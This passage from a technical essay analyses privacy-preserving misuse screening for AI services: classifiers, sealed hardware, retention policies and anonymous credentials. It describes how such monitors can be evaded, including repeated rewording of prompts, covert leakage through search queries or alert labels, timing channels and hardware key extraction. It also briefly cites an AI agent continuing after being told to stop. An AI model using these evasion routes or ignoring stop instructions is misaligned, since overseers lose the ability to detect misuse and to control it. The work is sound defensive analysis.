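A filter could instead look for prompts that are close in meaning to those on a list, comparing them by meaning as Tiptoe does with web pages. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes how researchers have used homomorphic encryption to find near-duplicate images privately. With text, somebody has to decide how close a prompt must be to count as a match. A question about how to recognise a fraudulent email is close to a request to write one, so a filter loose enough to catch most rewordings of the request would probably flag the question too.

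A learned classifier can make finer distinctions, and Abelson and colleagues consider machine learning usually the best way to filter text. But it makes many more mistakes than matching against a list of images. Scheffler and Mayer calculate that the best perceptual hash they know of would produce about 135 false positives a day on the 4.5 billion harmless images that WhatsApp users were sharing daily in 2017. With exact matching, the expected wait for a single false positive is longer than the age of the universe. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, which would mean about 2.25 million false positives a day on the same number of prompts.

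A threshold like Apple's would help less with these errors. An honest account would average 30 false flags after 60,000 prompts at the classifiers' rate, but only after a billion photos at the rate in Apple's test. Few people will ever send 60,000 prompts, but a company's software might send that many in a day. The provider could count only recent flags or adjust the threshold to an account's traffic, though the toxicologist could still reach the threshold through repeated false flags.

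The threshold would also let a harmful user continue until they reached it. Someone with a large collection of abuse images is likely to exceed 30 matches, but a person planning an attack may need only one answer. A provider would therefore have to refuse each flagged prompt immediately, as the encrypted gate does, and could use the threshold only to decide when to open the flagged prompts for review.

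### Who runs the check, and who checks the classifier

Both designs depend on a cooperative client. SecureDNA's client is a DNA company that wants to screen its orders, and Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious company could make any sequence it liked. Apple's protocol does not guarantee a correct result if the device doesn't follow it, so Apple relied on its control of the operating system. Users who send prompts may not cooperate, so the provider would have to run the check itself, as with the encrypted gate.

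A classifier would also be harder to audit than a list. A child-safety organisation can look at each image on a list and confirm that it belongs there. A classifier consists of millions or billions of learned numbers, which can't be checked one by one in this way. An auditor could test it on 10,000 prompts and still not discover that it flags mentions of a particular journalist. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a classifier to detect an extra target, and that when the training examples are illegal or dangerous to publish, the public can't easily find out what it detects.

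A provider could adapt Apple's two-jurisdiction rule by flagging a prompt only if classifiers from two independent organisations both judged it harmful. Neither organisation could then add a target alone. If each classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.05% of harmless ones, and their errors were independent, both would flag about 90% of harmful prompts and one in four million harmless ones. Real classifiers would often make the same mistakes, so the false-positive rate would be higher. As with Apple's list, the rule would also fail if the two organisations agreed on a target without telling users.

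## Letting sealed software read the prompt when the provider's staff cannot

An encrypted gate lets a provider run its own filter on a prompt that none of its machines can read, but this is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Sealed hardware is much faster because it decrypts the prompt inside a protected part of the server. A program there can read the whole prompt, but the people who operate the server can't.

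### How a prompt gets inside

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes a system that summarises messages and suggests wording on Meta's servers. A request goes through these steps:

1. The server starts a sealed virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor keeps the key, so the server's own operating system and its administrators see only encrypted data.
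2. As the sealed machine starts, a security unit in the AMD processor computes a hash of its basic software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters even one bit. This software then checks the hash of the next layer, and so on up to the program that handles requests.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys for the connection and keeps the private one in sealed memory. The processor signs an attestation that covers the hashes, the public key and a random number that the user's phone has just sent.
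4. The phone checks the signature, the random number, and proof that a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare, lists this exact software. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. Otherwise, the phone encrypts the request so that only the program inside the sealed machine can read it.

The random number stops the server from reusing an old attestation. Including the public key prevents an administrator from substituting their own key while passing on a genuine attestation, which would let them read whatever the phone sends.

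Other companies release the key differently. Devices that use Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* encrypt requests only for servers whose software appears in a public log. In Google's system, an internal key store decrypts messages for the receiving program only after another internal system has checked the program's attestation. Google commissioned a review of its system from the security firm NCC Group. In that review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against a rogue administrator, but concluded that Google as an organisation could still extract users' data if it decided to. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model.

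Anthropic describes a design, Confidential Inference, that also uses attestation to decide which software may use the decryption keys. Cohere leaves attestation checks to a separate service, Intel Trust Authority, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Intel also makes some of the processors that the service checks, so a customer who distrusts Intel gains little from the separate check.

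Large language models also need graphics chips. Biderman, Narayan and Ré explain in *Mind the Trust Gap* that Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip with a confidential mode. The sealed virtual machine checks the chip's attestation before using the chip, and the two encrypt what they send each other. However, the H100 doesn't encrypt its built-in memory or the links between H100s. Meta counts on the packaging and high speed of these connections to make them hard to tap, and notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support encrypted links.

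### What it costs

Biderman and colleagues timed models of three sizes on an H100 GPU with and without confidential mode. Averaged over different numbers of simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced the requests handled per second by 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model but only 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting the instructions and data that the CPU sends to the GPU. A large model does more computing between these transfers, so encrypting them slows it proportionally less.

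Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. The overhead rose sharply when the chip handled 32 or more requests at once, which is more common in bulk processing than in conversation. These figures come from a research prototype on Microsoft's cloud that still required users to trust Microsoft.

A separate safety classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so sealing it may slow it down proportionally more. A probe should avoid most of this extra slowdown because it works on activations that are already on the graphics chip.

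Isolating users from one another takes more memory. Li and colleagues calculate that each user's private copy of a 13-billion-parameter model would take up about 26 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte chip could serve only three people at once. Most commercial services therefore let many users share one copy and rely on its software to keep their prompts apart.

In late 2025, Anderson and colleagues judged homomorphic encryption many orders of magnitude too slow for this kind of work. A year later, Bel-0 ran an 8-billion-parameter model under encryption about 70 times slower than normal. Biderman and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 4.6% when a model of that size ran in sealed hardware and handled 4 to 16 requests at a time.

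### What a filter can do there

A classifier in the sealed machine can read the prompt, the answer and the model's activations, so it should be as accurate as it would be on an ordinary server. The argument that an oblivious server can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones applies only to the staff outside, and only if nothing the classifier sends them depends on the prompt.

A sealed filter can also act on its own results, so it can run its strongest classifier only on suspicious requests, whereas an encrypted gate has to run it on every request. In the first worked example, a second check reduced about 1,100 flags per million requests to about 105, of which 90% were right. Sealed software can do that check itself and report only the 105, so nobody has to read the roughly 1,000 harmless conversations that the first classifier flagged by mistake.

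But if the second classifier adds a noticeable delay, an administrator can tell from the timing which requests looked suspicious. Meta designed its system to hide the amount of traffic between the main program and any classifiers, because it could reveal their verdicts. Hiding the delay as well would mean slowing down every answer or running the second check on every request, which would eliminate the saving from running it only on suspicious ones.

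Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system added no padding to its encrypted messages, so an observer could infer the length of both request and answer. Because refusals are often short, a very short answer to a long request would hint at a refusal.

### What may leave the sealed machine

A filter that only refuses requests doesn't need to send the provider anything. But then, as with the encrypted gate, the provider wouldn't notice if an update broke the filter.

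Counts can solve this without identifying anyone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a method for collecting statistics in which sealed software adds up users' data and releases only the totals, with random noise added. Suppose a filter counted its refusals this way, with ε = 1 and each user adding at most one to the total. The reported total would be within five of the true number more than 99% of the time, so the provider would easily notice if refusals jumped from 1,100 to 500,000. Adding noise to each verdict at the same ε gave about 270,000 false flags per million requests, so adding it after counting is far better.

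A provider that wants to act against individual users needs an alert for each case. The alert could be one bit, the whole conversation, or something in between. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes an example of the middle option, the limited signals from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

Limits on alerts do little if the program can send information out another way. When a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, Meta's sealed software writes a web search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. The software can send up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long. A 100-character query of only letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits, so a dishonest program could fit any 20-token prompt, which takes 313 bits to identify, into one query. Users can read the queries afterwards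 or turn web search off, and Meta doesn't attach their identity to the searches.

### What four services disclose about screening

Screening matters more as these services move beyond narrow tasks such as summaries. Apple (2026) invites app developers to use the powerful models on Private Cloud Compute. PPC Land reports that WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to an AI, runs on Meta's Private Processing.

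Apple doesn't mention misuse screening in its original announcement of Private Cloud Compute or in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the service's extension to Google's data centres in 2026. Apple's models may still refuse requests because of their training, and a filter could run inside the sealed servers. But a filter that sent suspicious prompts to reviewers would break Apple's promise to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request and never to make it available to staff.

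Google's own description of its service doesn't mention a content filter either, but its auditors, Anderson and colleagues, say each answer passes through sealed "AI Safety Modules", which check that it follows Google's policies and contains no copyrighted material. The auditors don't mention any alert to Google's staff when an answer fails.

Meta reveals the most, though mainly in passing. It writes that some models may classify their inputs, and that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can observe the results. Its list of logged components includes thresholds for "integrity checks" and an "integrity database", but Meta doesn't explain which kinds of misuse these are for.

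| Service | What the company or its auditors disclose about screening | Who can inspect the software |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | No misuse screening mentioned in the two announcements | Anyone |
| Google's Private AI Compute | A sealed filter on answers | In late 2025, only Google and auditors it admitted |
| Meta's Private Processing | Classifiers whose verdicts Meta can't see | Eligible researchers, but not the models or system prompts |

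The fourth service, Confer, is an AI assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) reports that Confer runs entirely on open-source software and aims to prevent anyone except the account holder from reading conversations, including the operator and the police. That leaves no text for a reviewer to investigate. If Confer put a filter in this software, anyone could study the filter.

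Apple, Google and Meta also separate requests from the people who send them. Each user's device presents an anonymous token that proves it may use the service, and an outside company can relay the traffic to hide the user's network address. If a sealed filter reported a harmful prompt, the report wouldn't identify the sender. Sealed hardware doesn't require this anonymity, so a provider could use the hardware with ordinary accounts and attach a name to each alert.

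### Privacy as a safety tool

Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy technology, argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, that such technology can also improve safety. Tetali said people usually present safety and privacy as a trade-off because they assume that safety requires broad access to users' data. Encryption and sealed hardware, Tetali argued, could support strong safeguards without routine human access and give customers guarantees that are easier to audit than a written policy. OpenAI has also advertised a job, *Researcher, Safety & Privacy*, for someone to develop ways of detecting harm without exposing sensitive data.

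The effect on safety depends on what sealed screening replaces. A hospital that would otherwise run an unfiltered model on its own computers might accept a filter in sealed hardware, which would be safer than no filter. But if a provider moved ordinary chatbot users to the same system, its reviewers could no longer read those users' conversations.

Tetali also listed difficulties. The first was trust boundaries, meaning which parts of the system users have to trust. For instance, Meta's search queries leave the sealed machine for ordinary servers, so a promise about the sealed machine doesn't cover them.

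Refusals are hard to appeal because nobody at the company can look up the conversation. The user has to supply it, and the company has to decide whether it is authentic. WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record their requests, the answers and the attestations. But the phone generates these reports, and an attestation shows which software ran but doesn't prove what the user asked. A sealed program could solve this by signing a receipt for each exchange, which the user could show to a reviewer.

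Investigating an incident raises a similar problem when the user does not want to help. If someone used a model to plan an attack, investigators would want the conversation, but Apple deletes the data after answering and gives its engineers no emergency access, even during a severe failure. If the filter missed the request, investigators would have nothing to examine.

Software updates make it harder to know what users are trusting. When people find a way around a filter, the provider wants to fix it within hours, but outside researchers need time to examine the new version. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A provider that released a new version every week and always took 90 days to publish it would have about 13 versions that nobody outside the company had seen.

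### A filter that users can check and attackers can't study

An attestation can prove that a server runs a particular filter, but someone has to examine the filter to learn whether it screens for nerve agents or for a journalist's name.

If the provider published the filter, people planning misuse could test rewordings on their own computers and send only one that passed. The provider would never see the failed attempts that might have led it to close their accounts.

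A public log of hashes prevents some abuses while keeping the filter secret. If every user's device checks the same log, the provider can't quietly give one dissident a different filter from everyone else's. Because Meta logs its integrity thresholds as a separate component, outsiders could also see when those thresholds change. But a hash doesn't reveal what a filter looks for, and users have to trust whoever keeps the log. Meta describes Cloudflare's log as a simple one maintained by a third party, without the tree of linked hashes that some other logs use to expose tampering.

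Auditors can examine a secret filter on users' behalf, but only as far as their time and access allow. Anderson and colleagues spent 100 working days on Google's system. They lightly reviewed more than 370 other services that it could contact, and had to rely on a screen-share demonstration for one claim about crash records. They covered the safety modules as part of the overall design, but didn't assess the rules those modules enforce. Similarly, Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which Ernst & Young examined, concerns the system that provisions Apple's servers.

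Audits also go out of date. In August 2025, Trail of Bits published *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) and NCC Group published its *Public Report* (2025), both assessing Meta's system. Meta updates the basic software of its sealed machines about once a week, so it could have released about 60 versions between those assessments and October 2026, when it revised its technical account. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes more continuous checking, in which anyone can examine the software with Apple's tools and earn a reward for reporting a serious flaw.

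A more promising approach is to keep the classifier secret and publish the program that controls what it can send out. Meta's design already divides its software in roughly this way. Its models and system prompts are private, but all its code is open to eligible researchers, and it stores the models in a format that can't contain executable instructions. A secret classifier can therefore only produce numbers, and code that outsiders can inspect determines what happens to them. (The same hardware can hide the classifier from the company that owns the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the model as one half of confidential inference, alongside protecting the user's data.)

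The published code could also cap the number of alerts. With two rounds of checks, the filter in the worked example needs to send about 105 alerts per million requests, so a cap of 200 would leave room for busy days. That cap would keep the provider from narrowing down what each user had asked by running a filter that flags half of all prompts. It wouldn't stop a filter aimed at journalists, which might flag only three people in a million. To prevent that, the code could load only classifiers signed by two independent auditors. Urgent updates would then have to wait for both signatures, unless the code let unsigned filters block requests without sending alerts, in which case a bad filter could still censor people but couldn't report them.

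### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the hardware keeps data secret. Meta acknowledges that researchers have bypassed sealed hardware under certain circumstances by attacking it from its host server. It also notes that AMD does not intend its protection to stop some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a program's use of shared memory caches.

In autumn 2025, researchers published two physical attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail worked on servers with current DDR5 memory. The processors encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way each time, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including some that sign Intel's attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one, and users' devices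 would send it their prompts. Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

Companies that run private AI services can't dismiss physical attacks so easily, because their own employees and contractors have access to the servers. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google server in its system and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestations rooted in hardware from at least two independent makers. Meta logs the identities of the processors it authorises. A key stolen from a processor bought on the open market shouldn't be enough to deceive a device that checks such a list. Meta also says it would consider switching the service off if a flaw weakened its guarantees and no fix was available soon.

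These attacks threaten users' privacy far more than they threaten screening. Someone would need access to the provider's servers to tamper with a sealed filter this way, and people seeking harmful answers rarely have it. But Anderson and colleagues warn that a determined user might extract the keys that identify their own phone to Google's system and use them to send unlimited requests, which would defeat any limit on repeated attempts.

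The anonymous routing that prevents attribution also limits the damage from a hardware attack. If an attacker has broken into one server in 10,000 and each request goes to a random server, someone who sends 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of reaching the compromised server at least once, and the attacker can't choose whose requests arrive there. If the routing system could read which account sent each request, an attacker who also controlled the routing could direct all of one person's prompts to that server. A provider that attaches names to requests to trace misuse therefore has to hide them from the routing system, for example by letting only the sealed program read them.

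## Patterns across many requests: kept logs, customer-held logs and anonymous accounts

A sealed filter screens each request in isolation if it deletes requests after answering them. So does a classifier on a service with zero data retention, if nothing from one request is available when the next arrives. Both miss misuse that is apparent only from several requests read together.

### Why finding a pattern takes memory

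OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later asks what security tools can detect. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and in one month 1,000 honest accounts ask the first kind of question, 1,000 honest accounts ask the second kind, and ten attackers ask both. Attackers then hold about 1% of the 1,010 accounts that ask the first kind. If honest people's interests are independent, only about one honest account asks both, so attackers hold ten of the 11 accounts that do. In reality, security staff ask both kinds of question as part of their jobs. If 50 honest accounts ask both, the attackers' share falls to 17%, but asking both is still a much stronger sign of an attacker than asking the first kind.

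To find these accounts, the software needs a record that the account asking the second question also asked the first. If it kept nothing, its input is the same whether or not anyone asked the first question, so it flags the second equally often in both cases, just as an oblivious server flags every prompt equally often. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia makes the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time.

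Instead of text, the provider could keep one bit per account for each kind of question, which would be enough here. Storing 100 such bits for each of a million accounts takes only 12.5 megabytes. But the bits cover only patterns that somebody thought of beforehand. If investigators discover a new method of attack, the provider can search the last month's prompts for earlier victims only if it kept the text. The text also helps a reviewer tell a hired security tester from a burglar.

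Anthropic gives two kinds of example to explain why it keeps prompts. Someone may reword the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through, or a state espionage or extortion campaign may become visible only when classifiers analyze many requests together. Stolen passwords and access keys are another hard case because requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

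It is less clear how long the memory should last. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without claiming that the period has to be 30 days. A longer memory catches people who spread their requests out, but it also accumulates more false flags. In the earlier encrypted-counter example, an honest account that sent 1,000 requests had about an 8% chance of three false flags. If the account sends that many every month and the counter keeps flags for three months, the chance rises to 58%. A provider that extends its memory therefore has to raise the threshold or adjust for each account's traffic.

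### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI already keeps abuse-monitoring logs on business customers for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Customers have to apply for an exemption, called zero data retention, and the dispute of 2026 was about whether this exemption should extend to the strongest models.

The exemption doesn't cover OpenAI features that need stored data, such as saved conversations and uploaded files. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on its GPU servers for up to 24 hours to avoid recomputing them. In return for the exemption, approved customers must make sure that their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

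### Three answers in one summer

Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention exemption for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. The new retention rule did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or business customers without the exemption. Customers with the exemption had to turn on retention in any part of their organisation where they wanted to use the new models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, the latest two added on November 9. Anthropic stores the text for customers who use its service directly. For customers who reach the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the text stays in that company's cloud. Anthropic's automated systems read the text and can pass a flagged conversation to one of Anthropic's approved reviewers. Flagged conversations may be kept for longer than the 30 days.

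On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which was meant to find the same patterns without ending zero retention. In one version, the text would stay on infrastructure the customer controlled. A second version, still in development, would store it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys only the customer had. In both, OpenAI's software would analyze related requests together and send the company a narrow signal about the type of activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites reports that Microsoft and Databricks were early testers, and that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

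The next day, according to The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that his company had been working on much the same thing with more than 100 customers. Anthropic published *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* on September 1. Under this plan, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

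| | Anthropic's retention rule | OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company the customer uses | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who controls the keys | The company storing the text, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
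| Whose software reads it | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

The third row is the same throughout. When the customer controls the keys, the provider's employees can't read the stored text, but the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. The customer could presumably block the software by withdrawing the key, but the provider could then stop serving the customer.

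Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers choose separately whether to store logs in their own account, use their own keys and have review fully automated. A customer that wants to exclude Anthropic's reviewers therefore has to choose fully automated review as well as moving its logs.

### What has launched since

The technical white paper that OpenAI promised for September has appeared, and the company's API documentation refers customers to one of its appendices. The documentation also lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as a setting. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use it and must provide their own storage.

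The same documentation describes two less generous arrangements. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention on particular models for particular customers after telling them in writing. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. In August the company had promised customers control of the keys to anything it stored for them, but the description of Private Retention does not mention customer-held keys. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read whatever its classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose this where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

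On November 25, OpenAI also began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has given no date for general release. Private Inference runs the model in attested sealed hardware, which protects a prompt while the model is working on it. Private Safety Processing covers what happens to the text afterwards.

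Anthropic is still rolling out its system to customers in phases. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the sign-up page, says that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to that traffic, and the company can withdraw the arrangement.

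This stopgap is awkward for Anthropic, which had called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests and now does without it for these customers. The exemption is easier to defend if misuse is much rarer among employees of known companies than among the public, which is plausible. But keys can be stolen from known companies too, and Anthropic cites stolen keys as a reason for monitoring.

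### What a category and a severity reveal

When Private Safety Processing flags a conversation, OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity. In the earlier example, with ten categories and four severity levels, one report carried at most a little over five bits of information.

Most reports carry much less, because nearly all of them are "no alert". If one in 1,000 is an alert, and the 40 kinds of alert are equally common, the average report carries about 0.017 bits. A thousand reports carry about 17 bits, less than four random letters contain. But if the software were rigged to smuggle text out through its choice of labels, 59 reports would be enough to spell out any 20-token prompt.

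What OpenAI learns from an alert depends on who sent the prompt. A biology alert would be expected from a vaccine company but surprising from an accounting firm. A run of cybersecurity alerts from a law firm might suggest that one of its clients had been hacked. The labels come with the customer's name, so five bits can confirm something the provider already partly suspected.

Five bits are also a poor basis for a decision. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against a customer, but its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the software made a mistake, so the customer has to. If a company sends a million requests a month and the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the company's staff would have 500 false alerts to read, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. A second automated check that threw out 99% of them would leave five. For customers of both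 providers, the quality of that second check matters more than the length of the signal.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customers often have good reason to investigate whether a thief is using their keys, an employee is stealing data, or an AI agent has kept working after someone told it to stop. Both companies designed their systems partly for such cases, and a customer's own security team knows better than an outsider what normal activity looks like.

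A company that resells access to a model has mixed motives for investigating misuse. The users who misuse the model are its paying customers, and investigating them costs money. But the provider has some leverage, because it can suspend the whole company if the alerts continue.

If the customer itself is planning the misuse, the alert warns it that somebody has noticed. The customer also holds the evidence, so it could delete the logs and move to another provider, or answer every alert by saying it had investigated and found nothing wrong. OpenAI would still have the category and severity, and could close the account on that basis. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the flags from pattern monitoring go directly to the customer, and Anthropic doesn't mention its own staff receiving a copy. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still catch requests that look harmful by themselves, but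 pattern monitoring was meant for misuse in which the individual requests look harmless.

OpenAI's Safety Retention can provide evidence in this situation because it lets reviewers read flagged text from a suspicious customer. However, OpenAI has to notify the customer in advance. A guilty customer would probably stop, which would prevent further misuse on that account but leave investigators with no evidence of earlier misuse.

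A provider could at least detect tampering. Each time it handed over a conversation for storage, it would keep a hash computed from the text and a long random number, and the customer would keep the text and the number. Without the number, the hash reveals nothing useful, even to someone trying to guess a short prompt. If the customer later produced an altered conversation, its hash would not match, and if a conversation had been deleted, the provider would know one was missing but not what it contained.

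Both companies rely on vetting their customers. OpenAI approves them individually, and Anthropic checks eligibility. Axios reports that OpenAI's system is not available on consumer ChatGPT plans. Vetting lowers the base rate of misuse and gives the provider somebody to sue, so it is reasonable to demand less evidence from a bank than from an anonymous member of the public. A trouble-free year with banks would not show that the same arrangement is safe for everybody.

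### Appeals

A customer can appeal against an alert by sharing the flagged conversation with OpenAI, but this gives up the privacy the customer was paying for. Some customers can't share the conversation at all. A law firm, for example, may have no right to show OpenAI a client's documents, even to save its own account.

An outside reviewer accepted by both sides and cleared to read privileged material could examine the conversation and report only whether the alert was right. The reviewer could use the stored hash to confirm that the text was genuine. This would be slow and expensive, but serious disputes between a provider and a large customer should be rare enough to make it practical.

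Appeals matter less in Anthropic's version, because the customer's own staff clear the false flags. A customer could still need to contest a decision by Anthropic's other enforcement systems. Gogia's comment that zero retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer applies to both companies' new systems.

### A duty to report, but not to look

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the national clearing house, once they have actual knowledge of it. The service must preserve the contents of the report for a year, so it can't apply zero retention to material it has reported.

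Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or search for such material. This restraint has a constitutional reason. If the government made companies search, courts could treat them as its agents, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would then apply to them. Evidence that a company found without a warrant might be thrown out.

Under both zero retention and Private Retention, OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, and keeps an image for human review if the classifier detects possible abuse material. This exception can expose innocent images too. If a hospital submitted 100,000 clinical photographs of children and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, about 100 private medical images would go to OpenAI's reviewers.

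A provider that ran its model entirely on encrypted data would not break any duty under this section by failing to report what it couldn't see. The duty is harder to apply if the provider sees only a label, such as "child abuse material, severe", and can't open the image. It is unclear whether a label from a fallible classifier counts as actual knowledge, and the provider would have very little to put in the report. OpenAI avoids the problem by making these images an exception to its privacy rules.

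### Showing the prompt and hiding the sender

All the designs so far hide what a person asked. The reverse arrangement lets the provider read every prompt without learning who sent it. The provider can then classify, refuse and flag prompts as accurately as it does now.

The first component is a relay run by a separate company. The user's device encrypts the prompt for the provider and sends it through the relay, which sees the user's network address but can't read the prompt. The provider reads the prompt but sees only the relay's address. As with two-server private information retrieval, the protection fails if the two companies compare records.

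A relay achieves little if the user then logs in, so the user also needs a way to prove that they have paid without giving a name. David Chaum invented blind signatures for this purpose in the early 1980s, with electronic cash in mind. Here is the method with very small numbers, keeping only remainders after division by 33. The provider signs a number by raising it to the 7th power with a secret exponent, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it:

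1. The user's device picks a token, 5, and a random number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 from the user's named account.
2. The provider deducts the payment and signs the 7. The result, 7⁷, leaves 28.
3. The device divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, which is the provider's signature on 5.
4. Later, the device sends a prompt through the relay with the token 5 and the signature 14. The provider computes 14³, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid. It then adds 5 to a list of used tokens.

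The provider never saw the 5 or the 14 when it signed. For every token that the device could have chosen, exactly one random number would have turned it into 7, so the provider can't connect the token to the account. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and hash the token first so that nobody can forge new signatures from old ones.)

### Limits and bans without names

A provider can limit anonymous users by issuing each account only 20 tokens a day. A more flexible method gives each user a credential, a secret number the provider has certified without seeing it. For each request, the device feeds the secret, the date and a counter into a pseudorandom function and sends the resulting tag, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the secret is certified and the counter is between 1 and 20. A 21st request would have to reuse a counter, which would produce a tag the provider had already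 seen that day. Tags from different requests otherwise look unrelated. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes such a scheme, which can also identify a user who exceeds the limit.

*Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2007) shows how a service can ban people without finding out who they are. Roughly, each request comes with a ticket containing a random base and that base raised to the power of the user's secret number. Only the remainder after division by a fixed number is kept. If the fixed number is 23, a user whose secret is 4 might send the base 2 with 2⁴ = 16, and next time the base 3 with 12, the remainder of 3⁴ = 81. With large numbers, nobody else can feasibly tell that the two tickets came from the same person.

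If the first request was an attempt to write malware, the provider puts the ticket (2, 16) on a public list. From then on, every user has to prove in zero knowledge that their secret did not produce any ticket on the list. Someone whose secret is 6 can do this, because 2⁶ leaves 18 rather than 16, but the person whose secret is 4 can't and gets no more answers.

The proof gets longer as the list of bans grows. If each entry took a millisecond, a list of 10,000 bans would add ten seconds to every request. The ban also works only if people can't easily get a second credential. With free accounts and disposable email addresses, a banned user would be back in minutes, so whoever issues the credentials has to check identities, perhaps by requiring a passport or a bank card, even though the provider can't connect those identities to prompts later.

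### A memory that the user carries

Tokens and ban lists don't help the provider find the pair of questions in Houze's example, because it can't tell that both came from one person. Linking them requires some record of the user's past requests, which the user's own credential can hold in a form the user can't alter.

Suppose the credential contains a hidden record with one bit for each kind of question. Whenever the user sends a prompt, the provider reads it and updates the matching bit without seeing the rest of the record. The provider also marks the old credential's serial number as used, so the user can't go back to that version. Before answering a question about what security tools can detect, the provider demands a proof that the bit for software weaknesses is not set. A user who has already asked about software weaknesses can't provide the proof, and the provider learns only that this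 unknown sender once asked about them. The stateful credentials of Coull and colleagues, which can stop a consultant from opening two rival banks' files, work similarly.

Like any memory made of bits, the record covers only patterns that somebody chose in advance. It would also block the hired security tester, unless her credential included a hidden statement that she was a vetted researcher. If a provider banned her by mistake, she could appeal by proving that the blocked ticket was hers, but she would then give up her anonymity for that prompt.

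In the next table, every arrangement keeps refusing and flagging intact.

| What the user presents | Attributing | Linking | Investigating and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary login, sent through a relay | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A blind-signed token | Lost | Lost, except within a conversation | The text, but no name |
| A credential with a daily limit | Lost for users who stay within the limit | Lost, though the provider can cap requests | The text, but no name |
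| A credential checked against a ban list | The provider can block the sender but not name them | Lost, though bans carry over | The text, but no name |
| A credential with a hidden record | The provider can block the sender but not name them | Kept for patterns chosen in advance | The text, but no name |

Requests in the same conversation can still be linked because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Starting a new conversation with a new token breaks the link.

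### Who gains from anonymity

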